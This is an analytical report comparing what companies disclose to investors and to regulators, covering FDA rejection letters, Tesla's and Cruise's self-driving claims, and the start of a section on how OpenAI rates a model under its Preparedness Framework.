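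The 14% figure overstates how much investors missed, because the letters averaged about 11 statements each and some must have been minor. Companies were more forthcoming about requests for new clinical trials, which the FDA made in 32 of the letters. Of the associated press releases, 59% mentioned the request, according to Fierce Biotech's *Turns out drugmakers don't tell the whole truth about FDA rejections*. A new trial is expensive and can delay a drug by years, so 59% is surprisingly low. Importance alone doesn't explain what companies left out. In seven letters the FDA reported higher death rates among people who took the drug, and only one press release included that fact, as MedPage Today (2015) reported.

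Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that statements in the companies' press releases were "typically accurate" but gave an incomplete account of the FDA's reasons. An investor who checked every sentence of a release would have found few errors. Similarly, fact-checking Larch's funding pitch would not reveal its weaker test result.

Companies disclosed even less about refusals that come earlier in the application process. Within 60 days of receiving an application, the FDA can decline to review it because essential material is missing, and it then sends a *refuse-to-file letter*. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues examined 103 of these letters, sent from 2008 to 2017, in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), again with access to the confidential originals. They searched press releases and SEC filings for mentions of the letters. Companies had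 disclosed 16 of the 103 letters and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave across all of them. No company published a full letter.

About 85% of the reasons the FDA gave in the letters were scientific, and nearly a third concerned safety or effectiveness. In a quarter of the letters, the FDA noted problems it had raised with the company before the application.

| Type of company | Letters disclosed | FDA reasons disclosed |
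|---|---|---|
| Listed in the US | 14 of 42 (33%) | 20 of 194 (10%) |
| Private | 1 of 35 (3%) | 5 of 273 (2%) |
| Foreign, not listed in the US | 1 of 26 (4%) | 10 of 177 (6%) |
| More than 1,250 employees | 5 of 51 (10%) | 2 of 235 (1%) |
| Fewer than 1,250 employees | 11 of 51 (22%) | 33 of 408 (8%) |

Securities law probably explains much of the table. Listed companies must tell shareholders about material facts, and a refusal is more likely to be material to a small company with one promising drug than to a large one with dozens. The only private company that disclosed a letter did so in an SEC filing, because it was preparing to list its shares.

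Private companies may have told their backers about the letters in confidence, but Chahal and colleagues looked only at public statements. They also didn't check what foreign firms filed with regulators at home. But they counted even a vague or partial mention as disclosure, so the true rates may be lower than those in the table. Both studies come from inside the FDA and were used to argue for publishing the letters. The counts are simple enough that this probably doesn't matter much, but at the time nobody outside the agency could have repeated them.

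### The FDA starts to publish its letters

An FDA task force proposed releasing complete response letters in 2010, but the agency didn't act on it. *An Incomplete Response*, a guest column in Life Science Leader by the head of an advocacy group, quotes Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner. He attributed the delay to the staff needed to redact the letters and said industry objections were never the issue.

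In July 2025 the FDA put more than 200 complete response letters in a public database. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that they all concerned drugs the FDA had later approved and that most were already public. The FDA made a larger change in September, when it released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications, with the companies' names, and promised to release new letters promptly. One reason it gave in its announcement was to provide fuller information to investors and shareholders.

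The FDA has not kept this promise consistently. In April 2026 it stopped publishing the letters after a law firm petitioned against the policy on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It posted 14 new letters on July 10, days after confirming the pause, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA complete response letters dataset* (2026) counted 458 letters in the database in mid-August. On October 2 the agency still defended the policy in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), citing the finding that companies had left out 85% of its safety and effectiveness concerns. Six weeks later, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the agency appeared to have stopped publishing again.

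A company's position changes even if publication of its complete response letter is only likely, because investors and lawyers could compare the letter with the company's press release. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), written for drug companies, warns that plaintiffs and enforcement agencies may cite any discrepancy.

At least one company has disclosed more than it had to. After the FDA rejected its drug for a rare disease in February 2026, Disc published the letter along with its own announcement, and its chief executive called this "a new standard", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. One example is weak evidence of a general change. To test for such a change, outsiders can now try repeating Lurie's count with published letters from before and after September 2025.

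### Applying these findings to AI

In the European cases, firms distorted their accounts most where the accounts determined the tariff. This suggests that outsiders should be most suspicious of an AI developer's modesty about the test results that decide whether a model crosses a capability threshold. A modest remark in an interview deserves less suspicion because it triggers no duty. Free-riding restrained some petitioners, but it probably won't restrain AI developers, because a tariff benefits a whole industry, while a low rating under a company's own safety policy spares only that company the extra safeguards.

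The evidence from the European firms suggests that developers will be less inclined to understate their models' capabilities when they are raising money. But the firms' restraint depended on lenders and trade officials using the same accounts, whereas Larch can raise money on one test result and report another to its regulator. The drug studies also suggest that private developers may disclose little unfavorable information, since private drug companies publicly disclosed only one refusal in 35.

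Accounting also limits how far a company can distort its reported profit. Auditors check the books, cash is hard to misstate, and many accruals reverse. For example, a company that writes off too many unpaid bills this year reports extra profit when the customers pay. The preliminary European estimate of the distortion was about 1% of assets in each direction. Nothing similar limits the gap between Larch's two scores, and a low score this year need not be followed by a high one later.

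AI has no close equivalent of Jones's prediction either. Jones could work out what a firm's accruals should have been because companies report the same quantities every year. AI developers change their tests as models become too capable for them, along with the tools and number of attempts they allow. To estimate how far a developer had understated a new model's capabilities, a researcher would need results for several of its earlier models on the same tests, with the same tools and number of attempts.

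Shared standards might help honest developers as well as sceptical outsiders. Sun, Wei and Xie (2025), in *Accounting Standards and Antidumping Investigations*, studied exporters accused of dumping in more than 3,200 investigations. When an exporter's country adopted international accounting standards, the exporter became more likely to clear itself, and the effect was larger where the old national rules had differed more from the international ones. The researchers can't fully tell whether officials trusted the new accounts more or exporters dumped less once it was harder to hide. Either would be a good reason for AI developers to agree on how to run and report their tests.

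An equivalent of the FDA's letters is harder to find for AI, because developers don't need approval from California or New York before they release a model, so no official writes down what is wrong with it. The closest equivalent is the confidential risk summaries that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Its staff could compare these with what the same companies tell investors and publish only the totals, much as Chahal and colleagues reported percentages without identifying any company or drug. But the developers write the summaries themselves, whereas the FDA's reviewers had examined the drug applications and reached their own conclusions. A comparison in California could reveal that a company had described its model differently to investors and to the state, but officials would still have to test the model to find out which description was true.

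## Tesla: self-driving claims to investors and to California

Tesla sells electric cars with driver-assistance software, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has told investors for years that the cars will soon drive themselves. Tesla's lawyers and engineers made more modest claims to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides who may operate self-driving cars on the state's roads. Records of both sets of claims exist from the same few months of 2020 and 2021, and enough time has passed to judge which were more accurate.

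### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver takes over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as one city. Ars Technica gives Waymo's taxi service around Phoenix as an example. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could.

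The legal line falls between Levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for driving passes from the person to the system. California requires a company to get a permit before it puts a car of Level 3 or higher on public roads. The DMV publishes a yearly report of the miles that companies drive autonomously and how often a human had to take over. According to Electrek's *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*, Tesla reported few of these miles and explained that it tested its autonomous system on private roads in California and in states with looser disclosure rules. The report didn't include miles that customers drove with Level 2 software.

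An automation level describes who is responsible for the driving, which isn't quite the same as how well the car drives. A car could finish a hundred trips unaided and still be Level 2 if its maker told the driver to keep watching. Tesla could therefore tell the DMV that its software was Level 2 and praise the same software to investors without contradicting itself. Tesla's statements about what the software couldn't do and what it would become are more revealing.

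### What Tesla told each audience

In October 2020 Tesla released a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software to a few dozen owners. California's DMV asked how it worked and whether Tesla would relax supervision after a wider release. Tesla replied in November that the software could not recognize or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather or unmapped roads, among other things (Axios, *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous*, 2021).

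DMV officials rode in the car that month and found that it "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own", according to a later letter from the agency's director quoted in techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. After consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley, the agency agreed with Tesla that the system was Level 2.

In December Tesla's associate general counsel, Eric Williams, wrote to the DMV about City Streets, the feature that steers the car through junctions and along ordinary roads. He expected the final release to be "largely unchanged", with no "significant enhancements" that would make the car responsible for the driving, and said it would remain Level 2. Tesla would release "true autonomous features" separately, after testing them and obtaining permits. On December 28 Williams confirmed by email that the whole FSD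 package, which cost buyers $10,000, was Level 2, as Autoblog reported. In an interview the same month, Musk said he was "extremely confident" that Teslas would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021.

Musk repeated the forecast to investors on January 27, 2021. Claims Journal quoted him as saying he was "highly confident the car will be able to drive itself" more reliably than a human that year. According to Rev's *Tesla, Inc. TSLA Q4 2020 Earnings Call Transcript* (2021), he also said that when he drove the latest version, the car now needed no interventions more often than not, even on a complex drive.

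Musk then put an explicit dollar value on self-driving, which few claims to investors do. He said a car that could work as a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, might be in use for 60 hours a week instead of 12. Even if self-driving only doubled a car's usefulness, $50 billion of car sales would bring in about another $50 billion, nearly all profit. At twenty times earnings, that would make Tesla worth $1 trillion. Musk offered this calculation as a way to justify the share price and suspected that some investors already reasoned this way.

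Six weeks later, on March 9, DMV officials held a call with Tesla and asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, to assess Musk's forecast from an engineering perspective. Miguel Acosta, who ran the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, recorded the answer in a memo included in the California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021): "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ." Tesla was at Level 2, and to reach the higher levels, its cars would have to travel one or two million miles per driver intervention. Tesla told the DMV that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" and that it couldn't say whether that rate would bring Level 5 by the end of the year.

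The memo is Acosta's summary, so its famous sentence may be blunter than anything Moore said. But Acosta had little reason to invent it, and the DMV's follow-up letter in April again recorded that Tesla described City Streets as Level 2, "notwithstanding other public messaging" about full automation.

### Whether extrapolation explains the gap

Tesla's two accounts of the present system are mostly consistent, because a car that usually finishes a trip without help can still fail to notice a fire engine. Musk told investors what the system usually did, and Tesla's lawyers told the DMV about the exceptions, much as Larch would report a different test to each audience. A driverless car has to handle the exceptions too, so an investor who knew only Musk's account would have badly misjudged how much work remained.

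Electrek argued in 2021 that the forecasts didn't conflict either. City Streets was one feature, and Tesla could later add another that took responsibility for driving. Musk had some basis for expecting a different system. He had told investors on the same call that Tesla was rebuilding its software to learn from video instead of single images.

Ars Technica found this harder to accept. Musk had always said that driverless operation would come from steadily improving the existing software, but the December letter described it as a separate development that had yet to go through testing. When an investor asked Musk why he expected Level 5 in 2021, he cited the technical roadmap and the progress "between each beta iteration". He was therefore extrapolating from software that Tesla's lawyer expected to remain Level 2.

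A rough calculation shows how much improvement the extrapolation required. Suppose the average drive was ten miles long, half of all drives needed no intervention, and interventions came at random. Drivers would then have intervened about once every 14 miles. To reach one intervention per million miles by the end of December, Tesla would have had to double that distance 16 times in 48 weeks, or once every three weeks. If nine drives in ten had needed no intervention, Tesla would still have had to double the distance more than 13 times.

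Tesla also had too little data to check such a forecast. By March, the 824 vehicles in its pilot, 753 of them driven by employees, had covered about 153,000 miles with City Streets. Even if no driver had ever stepped in, that distance was too short to show that the car could go a million miles unaided.

Musk may have had an easier target in mind. He spoke to investors about avoiding accidents, and cautious drivers often step in when no accident would have followed. But he also wanted the car to be at least twice as good as a human, and human drivers crash so rarely that 153,000 miles would provide little evidence of whether it met that standard either.

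Musk therefore plausibly arrived at the date by extrapolating, which is roughly what he had told investors, but extrapolation doesn't justify being "highly confident". Investors heard that he was confident, but not the engineers' figure of one or two million miles or the admission that Tesla couldn't say whether it would get there in time.

### How the memo became public, and the money Tesla raised

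PlainSite, a website that publishes legal documents, released the 2020 letters in March 2021. On April 12 it used California's Public Records Act to request the DMV's notes of the March call. The agency sent the memo on May 6, with one portion blacked out to protect its officials' internal deliberations. Until then Tesla had been speaking to each audience separately. Farrell and Gibbons would expect a company with something to gain from both audiences to be least honest in that situation.

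Tesla's shares rose 1.3% the day after PlainSite published the memo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability*. Investors may have already discounted Musk's dates, or cared about other things. One day's price change can't show which, but the disclosure didn't lead to the penalty that the two-audience model assumes.

The largest share sales came before the January call. Tesla (2020) reported completing a $5 billion sale on September 4. On December 8, between the two letters to the DMV, the company issued a *Prospectus Supplement* (2020) for another sale of up to $5 billion. *Looking to build a monster cash pile, Tesla heads back* (Hull, 2020) reported that this was its third sale in ten months. IFR's *Tesla returns for US$5bn with 'dribble-out'* put the year's total at $12 billion and Tesla's cash at $19.5 billion.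 Anyone who bought shares in December could not have read the November list of things the software couldn't handle, because PlainSite didn't publish it until three months later.

With that much cash, Tesla hardly needed the January forecast to raise money. In April 2019, however, Musk predicted Level 5 by the end of 2020, and Tesla raised more than $2 billion that year after he had made several predictions about robotaxis. The timing is consistent with a fundraising motive but doesn't prove one, since Musk has made similar predictions when Tesla wasn't selling shares.

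### The DMV's case over advertising

Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports that the DMV accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and amended its complaint in November 2023. The DMV objected to wording on Tesla's website from May 2021, the month the memo came out, which said the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

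Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had "clearly and consistently" told customers to supervise the car, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). After a five-day hearing in July 2025, administrative law judge Juliet Cox found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days.

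The California DMV adopted the findings on December 16 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and that on February 17, 2026, the agency decided not to suspend Tesla's licence. Tesla complied with the DMV's order but contested the ruling behind it. In a complaint dated February 13, it asked a state court to overturn that ruling, arguing that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to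 reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

The remedy, a name change, came nearly five years after the advertisement. The case did not address Musk's forecasts, because the DMV regulates how Tesla sells cars, not its statements to shareholders.

### Why the investors lost

Shareholders sued Tesla and Musk over self-driving claims made between February 2019 and February 2023. Musk sold Tesla shares for about $39.4 billion in that period, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the case in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that she found that most of the statements either were protected forecasts, were too general to sue over, or were not false when Musk made them. The shareholders amended their complaint and lost again.

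They then appealed, and the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) upheld the dismissal on December 2, 2025. The judges sorted the disputed statements into three groups and found no adequate allegation of falsity in any of them:

- **Safety.** Musk hadn't claimed that the software drove more safely than a human. Tesla required an attentive driver, so the judges took him to mean that a driver with the software was safer than one without it.
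- **Capability.** Musk had called the system "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges didn't read this as a claim of full autonomy, since he had also mentioned that he still had to intervene.
- **Timelines.** At least four of the eight forecasts were plainly opinions, and the investors hadn't shown that Musk didn't honestly believe them.

The investors relied on Tesla's exchanges with the DMV, but the judges found that these didn't help their case, for three main reasons. Documents from late 2020 and March 2021 couldn't prove that Musk's earlier statements were false. Tesla had never told the DMV that his timeline was impossible, only that he was extrapolating. And the exchanges concerned only one feature, City Streets.

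The first reason wouldn't apply to statements Musk made after the late-2020 letters, such as his forecast on the January call. The third looks generous to Tesla, because Musk based that forecast on the progress of the same test software. The judges quoted the memo's remark about extrapolating but not the one about engineering reality. The second remark might not have changed the result, because the investors also had to show what Musk knew, and the memo doesn't show that Moore had told him.

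On intent, the judges cited Tesla's repeated warnings that development might take longer than planned. They agreed that Musk's hands-on management didn't show which facts he had learned. His share sales didn't help the investors' case either, because he sold after the bad news was out and may have needed the money to buy Twitter. The ruling isn't a binding precedent, but *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the panel refused in January 2026 to rehear the case.

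Two weeks after the investors lost, the DMV ruled that Tesla had misled its customers. The decisions are compatible because the DMV's case was about misleading product names, while the investors had to prove both falsehood and a guilty state of mind. The judges ruled that the investors' complaint hadn't shown Musk's forecasts to be fraudulent, not that the forecasts were reasonable.

A second group of investors sued Tesla in Texas in August 2025 over statements made from April 2023 to June 2025. CFO Dive reports that they accuse Tesla of hiding a "significant risk" in its self-driving technology. In April 2026, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the claims "nearly identical" to those it had already defeated, according to Law360's *Morand v. Tesla, Inc. et al*.

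Car buyers have struggled in court for a different reason. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that they couldn't sue as a class because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*).

### A new name in Europe

The German transport ministry got a quicker result than California did. On October 6, 2026, it called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, even with "Supervised" attached, because the driver remains fully responsible. Tesla had offered in September to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", and it now uses that name across Europe. In return, Germany agreed to support EU-wide approval of the system, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla also agreed that the car should exceed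 the speed limit by no more than 10%.

Tesla probably moved quickly because it wanted something that Germany could help it get. It kept the rest of its sales pitch. Lambert found that Tesla still promised on its German page that the car drives "almost anywhere" under supervision, and still ended the page by declaring that the future is autonomous and promoting its robotaxis. In the United States, Tesla was still selling "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month.

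### The forecasts against the record

Tesla's self-driving software still required drivers to watch the road in November 2026. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla video of a 93-year-old who uses the software to visit family. Yet the company's support page warns that no feature replaces an attentive driver. Federal safety regulators have been investigating reports of cars running red lights with the software on. They initially identified six crashes, four of which caused injuries.

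| When Musk made the forecast | What he predicted | Deadline | Time overdue in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | An owner in Los Angeles could summon a car from New York | 2018 | About 8 years |
| April 2019 | Level 5 | End of 2020 | Nearly 6 years |
| December 2020 and January 2021 | Level 5, or driving more reliably than a human | End of 2021 | Nearly 5 years |

Musk had also aimed for a million robotaxis on the road by 2020. Tesla now runs robotaxis in Austin, Texas. By February 2026 they had covered about 800,000 miles and had been in 14 crashes, or one every 57,000 miles. Osmonbekov estimates that this is about eight times the average rate for American drivers. The comparison may be unfair to Tesla, because people often don't report minor collisions and other drivers may have caused some of the 14 crashes.

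In 2021, Tesla engineer Moore described to the DMV a standard of one or two million miles per driver intervention. That is 18 to 35 times as far as the Austin robotaxis were travelling between crashes. A crash and an intervention are different events, but a fleet with that record was probably still well short of Moore's standard five years later.

Tesla's investors have done well even though the company missed its self-driving forecasts. On the January 2021 call, Musk justified a $1 trillion valuation by assuming that Tesla's cars could work as robotaxis. By October 2026, Tesla had what *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) calls a "trillion-dollar valuation", but the cars it sold to the public still couldn't work as robotaxis.

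## Cruise: "Level 4" autonomy and an accident report

Tesla described its software to California as Level 2, which needs no permit. Cruise, a San Francisco company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM), wanted to carry paying passengers in cars with no driver, so it had to persuade both the state and GM's investors that its cars could drive themselves safely. When a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a street in October 2023, the company had a reason not to tell either group.

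### The collision and what Cruise knew

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a Nissan driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light in San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet.

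Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm's investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise filed their report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services (Cruise, 2024).

According to the report, an engineer told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. on October 3 that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath it. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people. By 6:28 a.m. they had a link to the full 45-second, nine-camera video, which showed the dragging. Senior leaders met at 6:45 and considered whether to correct what Cruise had told the press.

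### What each audience heard

| Audience | What Cruise told them on October 3 | When Cruise disclosed the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Press | The car stopped immediately after hitting the woman | October 24, in a blog post |
| GM's investors | The account it gave the press | October 24, in the same blog post |
| California DMV | A summary without the dragging, and a video whose contents are disputed | October 13, by uploading the full video |
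| Federal safety regulator | A summary without the dragging; later that day, the full video | October 3 on video, November 3 in a written report |
| CPUC | A summary without the dragging, by phone | October 19, by sending the full video |
| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video | October 3, when they asked about it |

Cruise had a fair complaint about the first news stories, which blamed its car and left out the Nissan. But its leaders kept to their original statement even after learning about the dragging, because they thought editing it would damage their credibility. Well into the afternoon, staff kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop", and showed them a video that ended around the moment of impact. One employee wrote that leaders were leaning towards sharing nothing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

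On October 6, Forbes reported that a local politician alleged the car had dragged the woman. Cruise replied that it had "shared all pertinent information with regulators and investigators". By then, only one of its three main regulators, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had a copy of the full video.

On GM's October 24 earnings call, its chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that Cruise had "tremendous opportunity to grow and expand", according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits hours later.

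Cruise's staff prepared for questions about the dragging before they met NHTSA on October 3. According to notes from that preparation, the deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the video and wait for questions. The video kept failing on an engineer's home connection, and nobody told the officials what they had missed.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. and filed a written report about an hour later. NHTSA required the report to describe events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise omitted the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report said he hadn't known about it. He had sent the draft for approval to three people, including the deputy general counsel. A week later Cruise filed an update saying that nothing had changed. It added the dragging on November 3, after GM pressed for a fuller account.

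DMV officials said that the video they saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present said they had played the full version, and a check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. The engineer recalled saying that the car had entered a "minimal risk condition", a technical term for a safe stop, and a colleague also remembered him saying this. Quinn Emanuel doubted that anyone would have understood from this that the car had dragged a woman while trying to reach that condition. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency.

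### Whether Cruise meant to mislead officials

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument was that Cruise would hardly have sent the full video to one agency and played it repeatedly for city officials while trying to hide it from another agency. That is good evidence against a company-wide plan to mislead, but it doesn't explain the written reports. Some employees also recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

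In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that included intent. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the offence as giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Admissions that cost the speaker money and harm its reputation are usually strong evidence, but this one also spared Cruise a trial, and a company might accept a charge to avoid a trial even if it thought it could win.

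The two findings are hard to reconcile fully, but the charge was about a written report, while Quinn Emanuel relied mainly on Cruise's willingness to share the video. There is less doubt that Cruise misled the press, because its leaders knew that their account was incomplete and decided not to correct it.

### The penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

The DMV said it suspended Cruise's permits because the company's cars might not respond safely to pedestrians and the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service in every city and in November recalled all 950 of its cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned the same month, and in December the company cut 24% of its staff. Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

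The official fines were small by comparison. In June 2024 the CPUC imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise had also amended four of its crash reports to add missing details. The criminal case ended in a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years.

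In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the work. GM turned instead to driver assistance for privately owned cars.

The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, and Cruise had been valued at about $30 billion in early 2021. Losing its permits did far more damage because Cruise couldn't run its driverless service in California without them. California's and New York's AI safety laws let officials impose fines but don't require a permit that officials could withdraw.

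### Why "Level 4" survived and "fully driverless" didn't

GM shareholders sued GM, Cruise and several executives in Michigan over statements made between February 2021 and November 2023. On March 28, 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar ruled on which of their claims could go ahead (*In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, published by FindLaw). At that stage she had to assume the shareholders' factual allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether anyone had committed fraud.

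The shareholders alleged that Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per car to support its fleet, and that these workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Remote staff allegedly took over part of the driving 2–4% of the time, for example by directing a car to reverse or make a U-turn.

Judge Kumar ruled that none of this made "fully driverless" false. GM and Cruise had consistently explained that the phrase meant nobody was driving from inside the car, and Cruise had publicly disclosed its remote operators. Under California's regulations for self-driving cars, companies were also expected to use such operators. This public record helped the defendants, though an investor who heard only the phrase might be surprised by how often people stepped in.

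"Level 4" was different because SAE's technical standard defines it. A Level 4 system must do all the driving within its set limits and, if it can't continue, bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The defendants didn't dispute that a car fails this definition if a remote worker does any part of the driving. Cruise's use of remote workers could therefore make its "Level 4" claim false, even though it was compatible with "fully driverless."

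The shareholders also alleged that Cruise's cars stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and had to wait for staff to collect them. Cruise answered that a Level 4 car should stop when it has a problem. The standard does allow a car to stop in its lane in some circumstances, so the judge left the question for later, but both sides knew from the definition which facts they needed to argue about.

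Other claims failed for lack of evidence. The shareholders offered no figures on how human drivers perform, so they couldn't show that "safer than a human driver" was false. Dan Ammann, Vogt's predecessor, had said that Cruise operated with "the human out of the loop". The judge thought investors could take that to mean no human input at all, but the shareholders hadn't shown that Ammann knew, or should have known, that it was untrue.

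The court also decided which defendants would face the "Level 4" claim based on what each executive knew. GM's finance chief had called the cars "full Level 4", but the claim went ahead only against Cruise, Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer. Vogt and West had allegedly received monthly reports on remote interventions and briefings on the most serious safety risks. Judge Kumar contrasted this with the trial court's ruling for Tesla, where investors hadn't identified documents showing Musk that his claims were wrong. Executives apparently face less legal risk for repeating a technical claim if they avoid reading the test data.

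The judge also used Cruise's dealings with regulators to decide whether the truth about "Level 4" had hurt the share price. One step in that reasoning looks weak. When Cruise recalled its cars, it estimated that a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The shareholders converted this to 82 to 820 collisions a day, apparently by applying the rate to all driving in America, and the judge inferred that Cruise's cars would have failed frequently. But the cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total, so the estimate implies less than one such collision over that distance. The alleged stalls and remote driving are much better evidence that the cars failed frequently.

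Cruise and Vogt must also defend against claims over what the company told reporters after the accident. They argued that those statements had nothing to do with GM's shares, but the judge ruled that investment analysts would have used them to value GM. A company's statements to the press can therefore count in law as claims made to investors. GM's shares fell about 2.3% after disclosures on October 24, about 4.8% after disclosures on October 26 and about 3% after disclosures on November 8. GM also reported quarterly results on October 24, so the accident may not explain all of the first fall.

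The defendants had initially failed to contest one other group of statements, about how close Cruise was to running a business. In March 2022, for example, Vogt had said there was "basically zero incremental work to get to revenue". In February 2026 Judge Kumar released GM and its executives from the suit because they hadn't made those statements (Bloomberg Law, *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis*, 2026). The case against Cruise and its former executives continued. On May 29 the shareholders asked the judge to let them sue as a class (Kim, *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*, 2026).

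### Defined terms and shared incentives

AI developers have few terms as exact as "Level 4", but a capability threshold could be nearly as exact if the developer stated in advance the tasks, tools and number of attempts it would use. Larch could then no longer choose between 76% and 22% after seeing the results.

The Cruise ruling also adds to the legal pressure on companies to be vague. Cooley (2026) warns, in the heading above its discussion of the ruling, that technical jargon can hurt the speaker. Officials can counter that pressure by requiring companies to use a defined term to get something the companies want. Cruise, for example, could hardly stop discussing its cars' autonomy while it was asking California for permits to run them without drivers.

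In Farrell and Gibbons's model, having two audiences doesn't keep a company honest when both would punish it for the same truth. Suppose a company's product has a dangerous fault, and the company loses 2 if investors learn of it and 4 if the regulator does. It would lose 6 by telling both, so it has even more reason to hide the fault when speaking publicly than when speaking to either one privately.

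Cruise's account was discredited because there was a recording and the people who had seen or heard about it talked to each other. City officials watched the video, a politician spoke to Forbes, and another agency told the DMV about it.

An AI developer whose safeguards fail is in Cruise's position, because news that it lost control of a model would probably alarm both investors and regulators. A very capable model, by contrast, may attract investors while worrying regulators. The two-audience effect should therefore do less to keep a developer honest about its safeguards than about what its models can do. The incident reports that California and New York require may help, but Cruise's first report left out the worst part of the accident, so officials would need the underlying logs as well as the developer's summary.

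## OpenAI: an automated research intern and its safety ratings

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and rated it below the first threshold for *AI self-improvement*, a model's ability to speed up AI research. Three days later, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the rating in deciding which safeguards Astra needed, and the announcement was likely to impress investors. OpenAI had defined both terms, so outsiders can check whether the claims conflict.

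### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI rates its models under a safety policy called the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy tracks three abilities that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has a High and a Critical threshold.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
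| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
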